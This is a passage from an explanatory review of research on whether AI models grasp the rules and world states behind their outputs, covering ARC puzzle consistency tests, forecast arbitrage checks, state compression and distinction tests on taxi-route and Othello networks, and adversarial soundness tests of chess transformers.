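A stated rule may not be how the model solved the puzzle, but in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid followed from the rule. The comparison with people is less secure. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. It seems unlikely that all of these were unintended, but if they were, the human figure would be 26%, level with o3's. Nobody has tested whether people who saw numbers instead of pictures would also pick up on patterns in the numbers. An unintended rule isn't a mistake in itself, since a few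 examples usually fit more than one rule.

A rule that fits a puzzle by accident is less likely to pass when there are more test grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The highest accuracy on single grids was 63.5%, but the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Occasional slips also lower the all-ten score. But if a model had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the best model must have applied some rules reliably.

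### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the potemkin test to ARC and to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to do five tasks in separate conversations: write a program that carries out the rule, judge five candidate pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and find an input that would produce a given output. Other programs checked the answers.

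On 400 public puzzles, the five models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Much of this drop is expected because a model has to pass every test on the same puzzle. GPT-5.4 passed each test on 74% to 85% of puzzles and passed all five on 47%, compared with the 34% expected if the results were independent. The combined score can still rank models differently from grid accuracy. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer right grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often (39% against 21%).

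Some failures would also appear if a model repeated a single test. Beger and colleagues checked this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when it took each test once, and 20.2% of the time when it took one test five times. Without the test that involves creating new pairs, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. For this model, most of the disagreement between different uses of a rule is therefore hard to distinguish from inconsistency on a repeated test.

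Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers, using only programs that got the puzzle's own examples right. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with 99.1% of the model's right answers and 21.1% of its wrong ones. They take this as direct evidence of potemkins, but the contrast is largely built in, since a fully correct program can never agree with a wrong answer. How often the wrong answers occurred is more informative, and their counts for the five models together give these rates:

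| Wrong answers when the program fits the puzzle's examples | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a pair | 7% | 19% |
| Creating a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Finding an input | 10% | 30% |

Results on the public puzzles probably make the models look better than they are, because at least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly trained on them. The rates for the new puzzles, 50 that the researchers made by hand, are based on only 128 programs. Nearly half of those programs were Claude's, and many were only roughly right. Claude's programs fitted the puzzle's own examples in 60 of 100 attempts but passed the full set of checks in 25. Some of the errors on new puzzles therefore occurred because the model had not quite worked out the rule, rather than because it failed to use a rule it had.

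The models were worst at judging wrong grids made by people. On the new puzzles, they accepted 47% to 71% of these grids. Human mistakes often follow a related but incorrect rule, so rejecting them requires knowing the exact rule.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Researchers can check coherence even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, cited by Mancoridis and colleagues, proposed consistency checks for "superhuman" models, whose answers people may be unable to mark. Forecasts also can't be marked until the event happens.

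Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, a 50% probability that it won't. These add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong, whether or not the bill passes. If the model would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails, someone could sell the model both tickets for $1.10. Only one ticket will pay out its $1, so the seller is certain to gain 10 cents.

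*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this guaranteed profit into a score. It treats the forecasts as prices in a market where trading moves the price, and calculates the largest profit a trader could be sure of. Let *a* be the forecast for an event and *b* the forecast for its opposite. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *p* gains ln(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. The best strategy moves the two prices to values that add up to 1 and gives the same profit either way:

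profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

When *a* + *b* = 1, the profit is zero. When they are 0.6 and 0.5, it is −2 ln(√0.30 + √0.20), or about 0.0102. The trader gets this by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the model had given those prices as its forecasts, its logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, would also have been 0.0102 better, whether or not the bill passed.

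A pair of forecasts fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, so this pair only just fails. The score is more sensitive near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. For example, forecasts of 0.52 and 0.52 add up to 1.04, as do forecasts of 0.99 and 0.05, but the first pair passes easily with a profit of 0.0016 and the second fails with a profit of 0.0158.

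A model that answers 50% to every question passes this check, though its answers carry no information about the events. A model that gives 90% to an event that almost never happens and 10% to its opposite also passes. The check can show before the outcome is known that forecasts are wrong, but it can't show that they are right.

### Inconsistent answers from a system that knows

Contradictions don't prove that a model lacks understanding, either. People who understand a rule still make mistakes applying it, and many can use a concept well without being able to define it. People got more than a quarter of the ConceptARC puzzles wrong, although the designers meant them to be easy for humans.

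Explaining something well is a fairly good sign that a person can also use it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that this inference fails for language models because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury that gets new members every day. The new members read their predecessors' notes, and the jury must eventually return one verdict. A model may answer well because several rough heuristics happen to agree, or answer badly even though it contains a sound procedure, because competing mechanisms overrode it.

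On this view, a model that defines a haiku correctly and then writes a bad one may well have a correct account of haikus, but its definition does not reliably predict whether it will use that account. The same applies to a model that judges a chess position differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it.

Some evidence suggests that models have rules they don't always use. Allowing Claude Opus 4.6 to reason before answering raised the share of public puzzles on which it passed all five *PotARCin* tests from 21.8% to 37.6%. Some of this gain came from working out more rules correctly, since its success at writing the program rose from 48.0% to 66.8%. But its success at repairing corrupted pairs rose more, from 65.5% to 88.2%.

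## Whether a model recognises when two situations are the same

Players can reach the same chess position by different orders of moves, and from then on the rules treat both games alike. Anyone looking at the board can see that the positions match, but a sequence model receives only the moves and has to work out that both lists lead to the same place. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One checks whether a model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and the other whether it tells them apart when they lead to different states. Both tests use only the model's output.

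### States and continuations

The tests apply to any world that forms a deterministic finite automaton. Such a world has a finite set of states, and each input in a given state either leads to one particular next state or is illegal. An example is a small grid of one-way streets running east (E) or south (S), with a taxi that starts at corner 1.

```
1 → 2 → 3
↓   ↓   ↓
4 → 5 → 6
↓   ↓   ↓
7 → 8 → 9
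```

The nine corners are the states. From corner 5 the taxi can go E or S, from corner 3 it can go only S, and from corner 9 it can't go anywhere. The route EEE is illegal because no street runs east from corner 3.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about such automata in the 1950s. It implies that if an automaton has no duplicate states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For instance, the routes ES and SE both lead to corner 5, and the same four continuations (E, S, ES and SE) are legal after either. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that once two histories share a state, the differences between them don't affect what can follow.

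Two different states may still have many continuations in common.

| Corner | Legal continuations |
|---|---|
| 2 | E, S, ES, SE, SS, ESS, SES, SSE |
| 4 | E, S, EE, ES, SE, EES, ESE, SEE |

Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the interior. Here these are E, S, ES and SE. The boundary contains the minimal continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. For corner 4 against corner 2, these are EE, ESE and SEE. EES is also legal only from corner 4, but it isn't minimal because its first two moves, EE, already separate the corners.

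Both corners allow E and S as the next move, so a model that confused the two corners could still pass the next-token test. In larger worlds the interior can be enormous. For one pair of boards in cumulative Connect-4, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

### Scoring a model by hand

Suppose we give a model two histories, S, which leads to corner 4, and E, which leads to corner 2. After S, it accepts exactly the right continuations. After E, it makes two mistakes. It accepts EE, as if a street ran east from corner 3, and it rejects SE and everything that begins with it, as if the street from corner 5 to corner 6 were missing.

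Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces:

recall = (true boundary continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second) / (all true boundary continuations).

The true boundary consists of EE, ESE and SEE. The model accepts ESE and SEE only after S, but it accepts EE after both histories. It therefore recovers two of the three sequences in the boundary, so its recall is 2/3.

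Boundary precision starts from the model's own boundary, the minimal continuations that it accepts after the first history but not after the second:

precision = (continuations on the model's boundary that are legal from the first state but not from the second) / (all continuations on the model's boundary).

The model's boundary is SE, ESE and EES. It includes EES because the model accepts EE after both histories and separates them only at the third move. ESE and EES are actually legal only from corner 4, but SE is legal from both corners, so precision is also 2/3.

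The distinction test measures precision and recall on histories that lead to different states. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty, recall is undefined and the test reports only precision. For example, the routes ES and SE both lead to corner 5. If the model accepts all four legal continuations after the first route but rejects the continuation ES after the second, its boundary contains only ES. That continuation is legal from corner 5 after either route, so it isn't in the true boundary and precision is 0/1 = 0, even though every next move the model proposes is legal. If the model accepts the same continuations after both routes, its boundary is empty and Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1.

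The compression test measures coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that predicted the same non-existent street after both routes would still score 1. The random player of cumulative Connect-4 accepts every move after every history, which gives it a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A model therefore needs to do well on both tests.

### Deciding what a model accepts

A trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, so without a cutoff it would accept every continuation. Vafa and colleagues therefore set a threshold, ε, usually 0.01. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above ε, given the tokens before it.

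This cutoff turns a gradual difference into an all-or-nothing one. If a model gives a legal turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the turn counts as accepted after the first route and rejected after the second. The pair of routes then fails the compression test, although the two estimates are almost the same.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks they had trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each route lists its origin and destination, then compass directions such as N or SE, and then an end token, which is legal only at the destination. The state is therefore the current intersection and the destination, which gives 4,580² combinations, or about 21 million.

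They made three sets of training routes:

- Shortest paths are the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- Noisy shortest paths are the shortest routes after random delays, imitating traffic, have lengthened the streets (31 million routes).
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take random legal turns (91 million routes).

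On each set they trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The compression test then had four steps:

1. Choose a current intersection and a destination at random.
2. Build two different routes of equal length that lead to that intersection, by walking backwards from it at random.
3. Have the model complete the first route 30 times, using only tokens with a probability above 1%.
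4. Check that the model also gives every token in those completions more than 1% after the second route.

A pair fails if even one token falls below the threshold. For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues approximated the true boundary with continuations of up to five moves and the model's boundary with 30 sampled completions.

The table compares the results with two older measures, the next-token test and a test that uses a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity, in this case the taxi's current intersection. The true street map would score 1.00 on every measure.

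| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for unseen pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. Yet on the compression test, that network treated two routes to the same place differently nine times out of ten.

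The random-walk network almost never treats two different states as the same. But when two routes bring the taxi to the same state, half the time the network treats them as leading to different states.

The type of route evidently matters. The noisy-path and random-walk networks both had 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy-path network processed more tokens in total because it went through its data five times instead of once. The shortest-path network is harder to compare because it was much smaller and its training set had about a fortieth as many tokens as the random-walk network's.

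### How much the low scores show

When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token after each history, the random-walk network's compression score was 100%. It fell to 50% with full continuations. The Myhill–Nerode argument predicts this drop if the network confuses states whose differences appear only later. But a longer continuation also gives the network more chances to make an error. For example, 30 completions of 40 tokens each contain 1,200 tokens. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, only about 30% of pairs would pass (0.999¹²⁰⁰), even if the network always correctly identified where both routes ended.

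An experiment by Beckmann and colleagues supports this second explanation. When they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the random-walk network's score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although its internal activity almost always indicated the right intersection at the end of both routes.

The choice of threshold matters as well. These are the random-walk network's scores from a smaller set of trials:

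| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A lower threshold makes the network accept more, which improves compression but eventually ruins recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, and none of the four thresholds gives near-perfect scores on all three measures. But at 0.01% the network looks much closer to a coherent map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The two networks trained on shortest paths did not have a distinction recall above 0.34 at any of these thresholds.

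The tests have a different problem with those two networks, because they treat an unlikely turn as an illegal one. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The distinction test would mark the predictor down as though it hadn't learned that the street exists. The recall scores of 0.20 and 0.24 are therefore weak evidence about which streets these networks have learned.

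Their compression scores are harder to excuse this way, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the taxi's location and destination. However, the test's histories come from random walks, which may not resemble the direct routes in the training data. Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path network's compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

Later work shows that training accounts for some of the shortfall. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used six passes through the random-walk data instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after one. Ordinary training then gave a compression score of 0.65. Next-latent prediction, in which a network also learns to predict its own next internal state, raised this to 0.71. A network trained with a third method, JTP, scored only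 0.32, about half the ordinary network's score, although both produced valid routes 97% of the time.

Models trained on shortest paths have been harder to improve. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 passes through the shortest-path data, some of them to predict several turns ahead. Valid routes rose from 99.3% to 99.8% and the probe's accuracy from 92.6% to 96.7%, but compression precision rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Zhong and colleagues see a trade-off, since training that draws together histories with a shared future can also blur differences between states.

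### Drawing the map that the routes imply

Scores alone don't show what a model has got wrong, so Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. They fixed the intersections in their true positions and had each network generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of them. An algorithm then went through the routes one turn at a time. If a turn followed a real street, the algorithm drew that street. If not, it added a street in the stated direction to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue for as long as possible.

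The algorithm allowed at most four streets out of each intersection and only one in each direction. It abandoned any route it could not fit within these limits. Vafa and colleagues describe this as giving the network the benefit of the doubt, since the algorithm added a false street only when the route required one.

Even so, the random-walk network's map contained physically impossible streets, including one labelled northwest that ran east and others that would need flyovers. The algorithm abandoned 1,987 of the 6,400 routes (31%), although only about 20% were invalid. False streets had apparently used up the space that some valid routes needed, so a modest number of bad routes can spoil a large part of the map.

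Vafa and colleagues ran a control to test whether the network might have a correct map and just make occasional errors when writing out routes. They took valid routes and changed a randomly chosen turn in 20% of them, to match the network's rate of invalid routes. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes. They infer that such errors alone do not explain the network's map.

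The control rules out isolated, random errors. Changing one turn leaves the rest of the route as it was, so one short false street is usually enough to reconnect it. But the control doesn't test for the errors of a network that has the right map and loses track of its position. Such a network would give turns that suit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to invent much stranger streets to fit them. Teoh and colleagues used the same algorithm on their own networks. With next-latent prediction, the false streets were sparse and mostly confined to small areas.

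### Othello games

In Othello, two players take turns placing disks on an 8 × 8 board and turning over each other's disks. Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier trained one network on championship games and another on synthetic games. Both networks did well on the next-token test and when tested with probes. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games, picked board positions that at least two games had reached, and compared the continuations each network accepted after the different openings that led to the same position.

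| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games passes these tests, even when it has to accept complete games after both openings, so the strictness of the compression test does not by itself explain every low score.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that random or synthetic data teaches a network more about a world's structure than real-world data does, which matches their results for taxi routes. This is plausible because random play visits states that experts avoid. But the tests also favour networks trained on random games. Strong players rarely make bad moves, so a network that predicts their moves well should give many legal moves a probability below the tests' 1% threshold. The test boards also came from random games,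 which look more like the synthetic training data than the championship data. However, the networks trained on random or synthetic data also handled forced detours better, and that result doesn't depend on a probability threshold.

### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models from 2024 or earlier on puzzles about three people and three seats. The state is the set of seatings that the statements so far allow. "Anna is in seat 1" and "Boris is in seat 2" leave only one possible seating. "Clara is in seat 3" and "Anna is two seats away from Clara" leave the same one. The state is therefore the same after either pair, so any further statement that is possible after one pair should also be possible after the other.

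Because the researchers couldn't see the probabilities of individual tokens in these models, they asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason before answering. They tried five further statements for each pair of histories, and a model failed the pair if its verdicts on any statement differed between the two histories.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
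|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The first column gives results on puzzles whose statements fix the seating completely. GPT-4 solved all of them but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. Qwen's 0.53 was the highest compression score. (The text of the paper says that no model exceeded 40%, but its own table contradicts this.)

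A model could get GPT-4's score even if it didn't interpret the seating differently for each wording. Suppose it judges any single statement correctly 84% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Two verdicts on the same statement then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and all five pairs of verdicts agree 21% of the time. Frequent independent mistakes would therefore be enough to explain the result. But one mistake in six is a lot when there are only six possible seatings, especially for a model that solved every fully specified puzzle. GPT-4 was evidently less reliable at keeping track of several possible seatings than at finding the answer when only one was possible.

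These language models are all long out of date, but more recent ones have faced a related test. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives a model the initial state of a small discrete world and a series of events, and asks for the complete state that results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event but only 13% of the time after 64. If each event independently carried a 5% chance of a permanent mistake, accuracy after 64 events would be about 4%, so accumulated slips could account for the whole decline. Models also sometimes answered correctly for a longer history after answering incorrectly for a shorter part of it. Occasional slips explain this more naturally than a fixed misunderstanding of the rules does.

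### Worlds without a complete rulebook

The original tests need a complete automaton of the domain. Researchers have to know which histories lead to the same state and which continuations are legal, and the domain must have a finite number of states and no element of chance. Vafa and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation of their tests. It excludes most of the subjects people ask language models about.

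The equivalence itself extends to worlds with chance. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), two histories *h* and *h*′ are equivalent if

Pr(future observations | future actions, *h*) = Pr(future observations | future actions, *h*′)

for every possible series of future actions. Two card games, for example, would be in the same state if every way of continuing play gave the same chances of drawing each card. This definition compares probabilities directly, so it doesn't need a threshold for what counts as legal. In practice nobody can compare every possible future, and an experimenter has to choose a limited set of them.

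*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) uses a graded version of the compression test. Backtracking search solves problems by undoing a choice when it leads to a dead end. The paper pairs one search state with a different history and checks whether the model's predictions change. It also defines a measure of how much the predictions vary across histories that leave the same trace. Such a measure treats probabilities of 1.1% and 0.9% as a small difference, whereas a test with a 1% threshold treats them as a complete failure.

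Another approach compares the state a model reconstructs with the true state by what each allows to happen next. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), a model reconstructs a chess position, and the test compares the sequences of *m* moves that are legal from that position with those that are legal from the true one. Precision falls if the reconstructed position allows sequences that the true one doesn't, and recall falls if it rules out sequences that the true one allows. A misplaced piece therefore affects the score only to the extent that it changes which sequences are legal. The number of sequences grows quickly with *m*, so the test takes a lot of computation, and the score depends on the *m* that the researchers choose.

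Researchers can test distinction in software without writing down an automaton. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, studied models that predict the next screen of a phone app after an action. They built 800 pairs of histories in real Android apps. Both histories in a pair end on the same screen and continue with the same action, but they differ in something the screen doesn't show, such as where a file is or what the clipboard contains. The researchers found the correct outcomes by carrying out the action in the app. A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly.

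| What the three models received | Pairs with both outcomes right |
|---|---|
| Current screen and action only | 0% |
| Also the full history | 5–16% |
| Also the state, as recovered by a separately trained model | 60–77% |
| Also the true hidden state | 70–89% |

The zero in the first row is inevitable, because a model with no randomness must give identical answers to identical inputs. The other rows are more informative. These models could usually predict the outcome when they had the hidden state, but they were poor at inferring it from the history. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues swapped which of two objects an operation had succeeded on. Systems that summarised the history often gave the same answer for both versions, and some answers were wrong even when the summary correctly recorded what had happened to each object.

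The two histories in a pair always lead to different outcomes, so this benchmark has no counterpart to the compression test. A model that treated every new history as a new situation could in principle do well on it.

Ordinary language is harder to test because no app or rulebook determines which texts share a state. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) treats the writer's intent as the state, so a model should give possible replies the same likelihoods whenever two prompts mean the same thing. Someone must first decide which prompts those are. "Can you open the window?" and "Are you able to open the window?" may both be requests, or the second may be a question about whether someone with an injured arm can physically do it.

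## Legal sequences that lead a model into error

Researchers can test whether a sequence model understands a domain by making some of its moves for it. These moves are all legal, so a model that knows the rules and keeps track of the state should still continue correctly. But they lead to situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where memorised patterns that usually produce legal moves may fail.

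### Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa and colleagues tried this on their taxi networks. They gave each network an origin and a destination and let it choose its most likely turn at every step, but with a set probability they replaced that turn with another legal one. The replacement was either picked at random (a random detour) or the legal turn that the network ranked lowest (an adversarial detour). They allowed only detours that left a route of fewer than 100 steps to the destination.

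| Valid routes, by chance of a detour at each step | None | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, adversarial detours | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial detours | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
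| Random walks, adversarial detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path network seems to have failed on nearly every route that included a detour. The shortest paths in the held-out data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour (0.99³⁸), and the network completed 69%. Zhong and colleagues got almost the same figure, 69.2%, on 1,000 routes with their own shortest-path network, and their best training method raised it only to 73.3%.

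This network was trained only on efficient routes to the destination. After a detour, the turns so far no longer resemble the start of any such route, so the unfamiliar history may cause the failures as much as a poor representation of the streets does. The network trained on random walks has an advantage unrelated to how accurately it represents the map, because its training routes already wandered.

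The two Othello networks differed in the same way. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves at random, the network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, and the one trained on synthetic games completed 97%.

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest taxi test, with 75% adversarial detours, on 10,000 rides. The random-walk network stopped at the destination on 63.6% of them, compared with 51% (standard error 5 points) in the original test. It made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%, so nearly three in ten failures involved no illegal turn. The detours also put the taxi in situations that training almost never covered. In 32.3% of the situations it reached, the taxi had made at least 40 turns and still had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4% in ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the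 network losing track of the taxi's position on a largely correct internal map.

More training helps here too. Teoh and colleagues trained an ordinary network for longer on the random walks, and it completed 85% of routes with 75% random detours. Next-latent prediction and training a network to predict several turns ahead each raised this to 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 74% above, because Teoh and colleagues chose the origins and destinations differently.

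Vafa and colleagues note that their networks rank in the same order on detours as on compression and distinction, and take this as support for those two measures. The rankings differ for the networks of Teoh and colleagues. The one trained with JTP had half the ordinary network's compression score but did slightly better on detours (87%).

### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, turned the detour test into a deliberate search for errors. They ask whether a model is sound, meaning that its next move is legal after any legal sequence. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal continuations of a sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) the continuation that the model chooses. The model is sound if

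*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* that has a legal continuation.

Soundness requires a model to make only legal moves after every legal sequence, whereas the next-token test averages over typical sequences. A model can therefore score highly on the test and still be unsound, because a single legal sequence after which it makes an illegal move disproves soundness.

Soundness is a weaker standard than recovering every legal continuation, which Vafa and colleagues require. A chess model that never castles can be sound, because castling is never a player's only legal move. Balogh and Jelasity chose the weaker standard on theoretical grounds. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be sure of recovering a whole language from examples alone, even one that a finite automaton describes. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions,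 a learner can still eventually generate only valid sequences.

Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness in chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the game for studying whether language models track a world's state. The models receive only the moves, in a notation where e2e4 means a move from square e2 to square e4. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each. They trained four models with different objectives on each of six datasets. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained purposeful games, including 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

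### Choosing moves that invite a mistake

In the attacks, the model plays Black and a program plays White. Each game starts from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. The model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or marks the game as over when it isn't.

At each turn, the program gives every legal move *a* a score *f* and plays the highest:

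*a*\* = arg max *f*(*s*, *a*), over all *a* in *W*(*s*).

The attacks differ only in the score:

- The illegal-move oracle looks one move ahead. Its score is the probability that the model gives to its likeliest illegal reply after *a*.
- The board-state oracle uses a probe for the position of the pieces. Its score is the probe's error after *a*.
- Adversarial detours, adapted from Vafa and colleagues, favour the move that the model thinks least likely.

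In two baselines, White's moves are not chosen to cause errors. In one, White plays random legal moves. In the other, White plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model in effect plays both sides but cannot make illegal moves as White.

Suppose White has four legal moves.

| White's move | Model's probability for the move | Probe's error afterwards | Likeliest illegal reply |
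|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 0.9 | 4% |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 3% |
| D | 13% | 0.2 | 35% |

The illegal-move oracle plays D, the board-state oracle plays B, the adversarial detour plays C, and the baseline that follows the model's preference plays A. After D, the model may still reply with a legal move if it gives one a probability above 35%. The program then repeats the calculation in the new position.

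### No sound model

None of the 24 models was sound, and at least one attack succeeded almost every time against most of them. The table gives results for two models trained with standard next-token prediction. In the last column, each game began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening.

| Games in which the model went wrong | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
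|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| Random moves | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Board-state oracle | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Adversarial detours | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Model's own preference | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The model trained on random games looked excellent by the usual standard: 99.86% of its moves were legal in games it had not seen. The illegal-move oracle still beat it in 97% of games. Adversarial detours did no better than random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that, for the model, a very low-probability move is much like a random one.

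Some of these errors are false endings, in which the model wrongly declares the game over. For the same model, 44.5% of the oracle's games ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a false ending. Every random game in the training data ended according to the rules, so these false endings are real mistakes about the rules or the position. The case is less clear for the model trained on human games, because 70% of those games stopped early, usually when a player resigned. Some of its false endings may be accurate predictions that a person would have given up. When White followed this model's preference, the model went wrong in 29% of games, including 21% with a false ending and only 3% with an illegal move.

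The result also holds for the LLaMA architecture. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with it, and the illegal-move oracle led the model trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move 98% of the time.

### Which training choices helped

More training data improved the models most reliably. When White played random moves, the failure rate of next-token models fell from 95% with 500,000 random training games to 85% with 2 million and 67% with 10 million. The illegal-move oracle still succeeded almost every time, but its average game lengthened from 21 moves, counting both sides, against the model trained on the least data to 52 against the one trained on the most.

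Training on human games seemed to help even more, but part of that advantage comes from the model playing well. Against random moves, the model trained on human games went wrong in only 11% of games, which lasted about 50 moves on average. Most of these games must have ended legally and early, presumably by checkmate, which left the model little time to make errors. Good play also keeps the game in familiar positions. As the random opening grew from 20 moves to 40 and 60, the illegal-move oracle's success rate against this model rose from 67% to 79% and 86%.

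Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to give equal probability to every legal move, instead of predicting the one move a player made. They report that this objective improves soundness, but the attacks succeeded more often against most of the resulting models. The breakdown of results for the models trained on 10 million random games helps to explain this contradiction.

| | Next move | All legal moves |
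|---|---|---|
| Random moves: all failures | 67% | 87% |
| Random moves: illegal moves and false endings | 26% | 12% |
| Illegal-move oracle: all failures | 97% | 99% |
| Illegal-move oracle: illegal moves and false endings | 95% | 84% |
| Average game under the illegal-move oracle | 52 moves | 81 moves |

The model that learned all legal moves made fewer illegal moves and false endings combined, and it played for longer. The remaining failures are probably malformed outputs, such as a move with no starting square. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models suddenly failed once a game passed that length.

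Balogh and Jelasity infer from this collapse that the models don't represent the board independently of the game's length. A simpler possible explanation is that these networks learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and the codes for places beyond the longest game were never trained. Some of the LLaMA models, which encode place differently, could still make legal moves after move 150. The 67% for random moves therefore overstates how often that model broke a rule of chess in games of the lengths it was trained on. The taxi test avoids the problem by keeping a route of fewer than 100 steps available.

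### A correct board that the model doesn't use

The board-state oracle is surprisingly weak. If a model used the board state that the probe decodes to choose its moves, then moves that cause the probe to make errors should also cause the model to make them. The attack did cause probe errors, but the model trained on random games made errors less often against it than against random moves.

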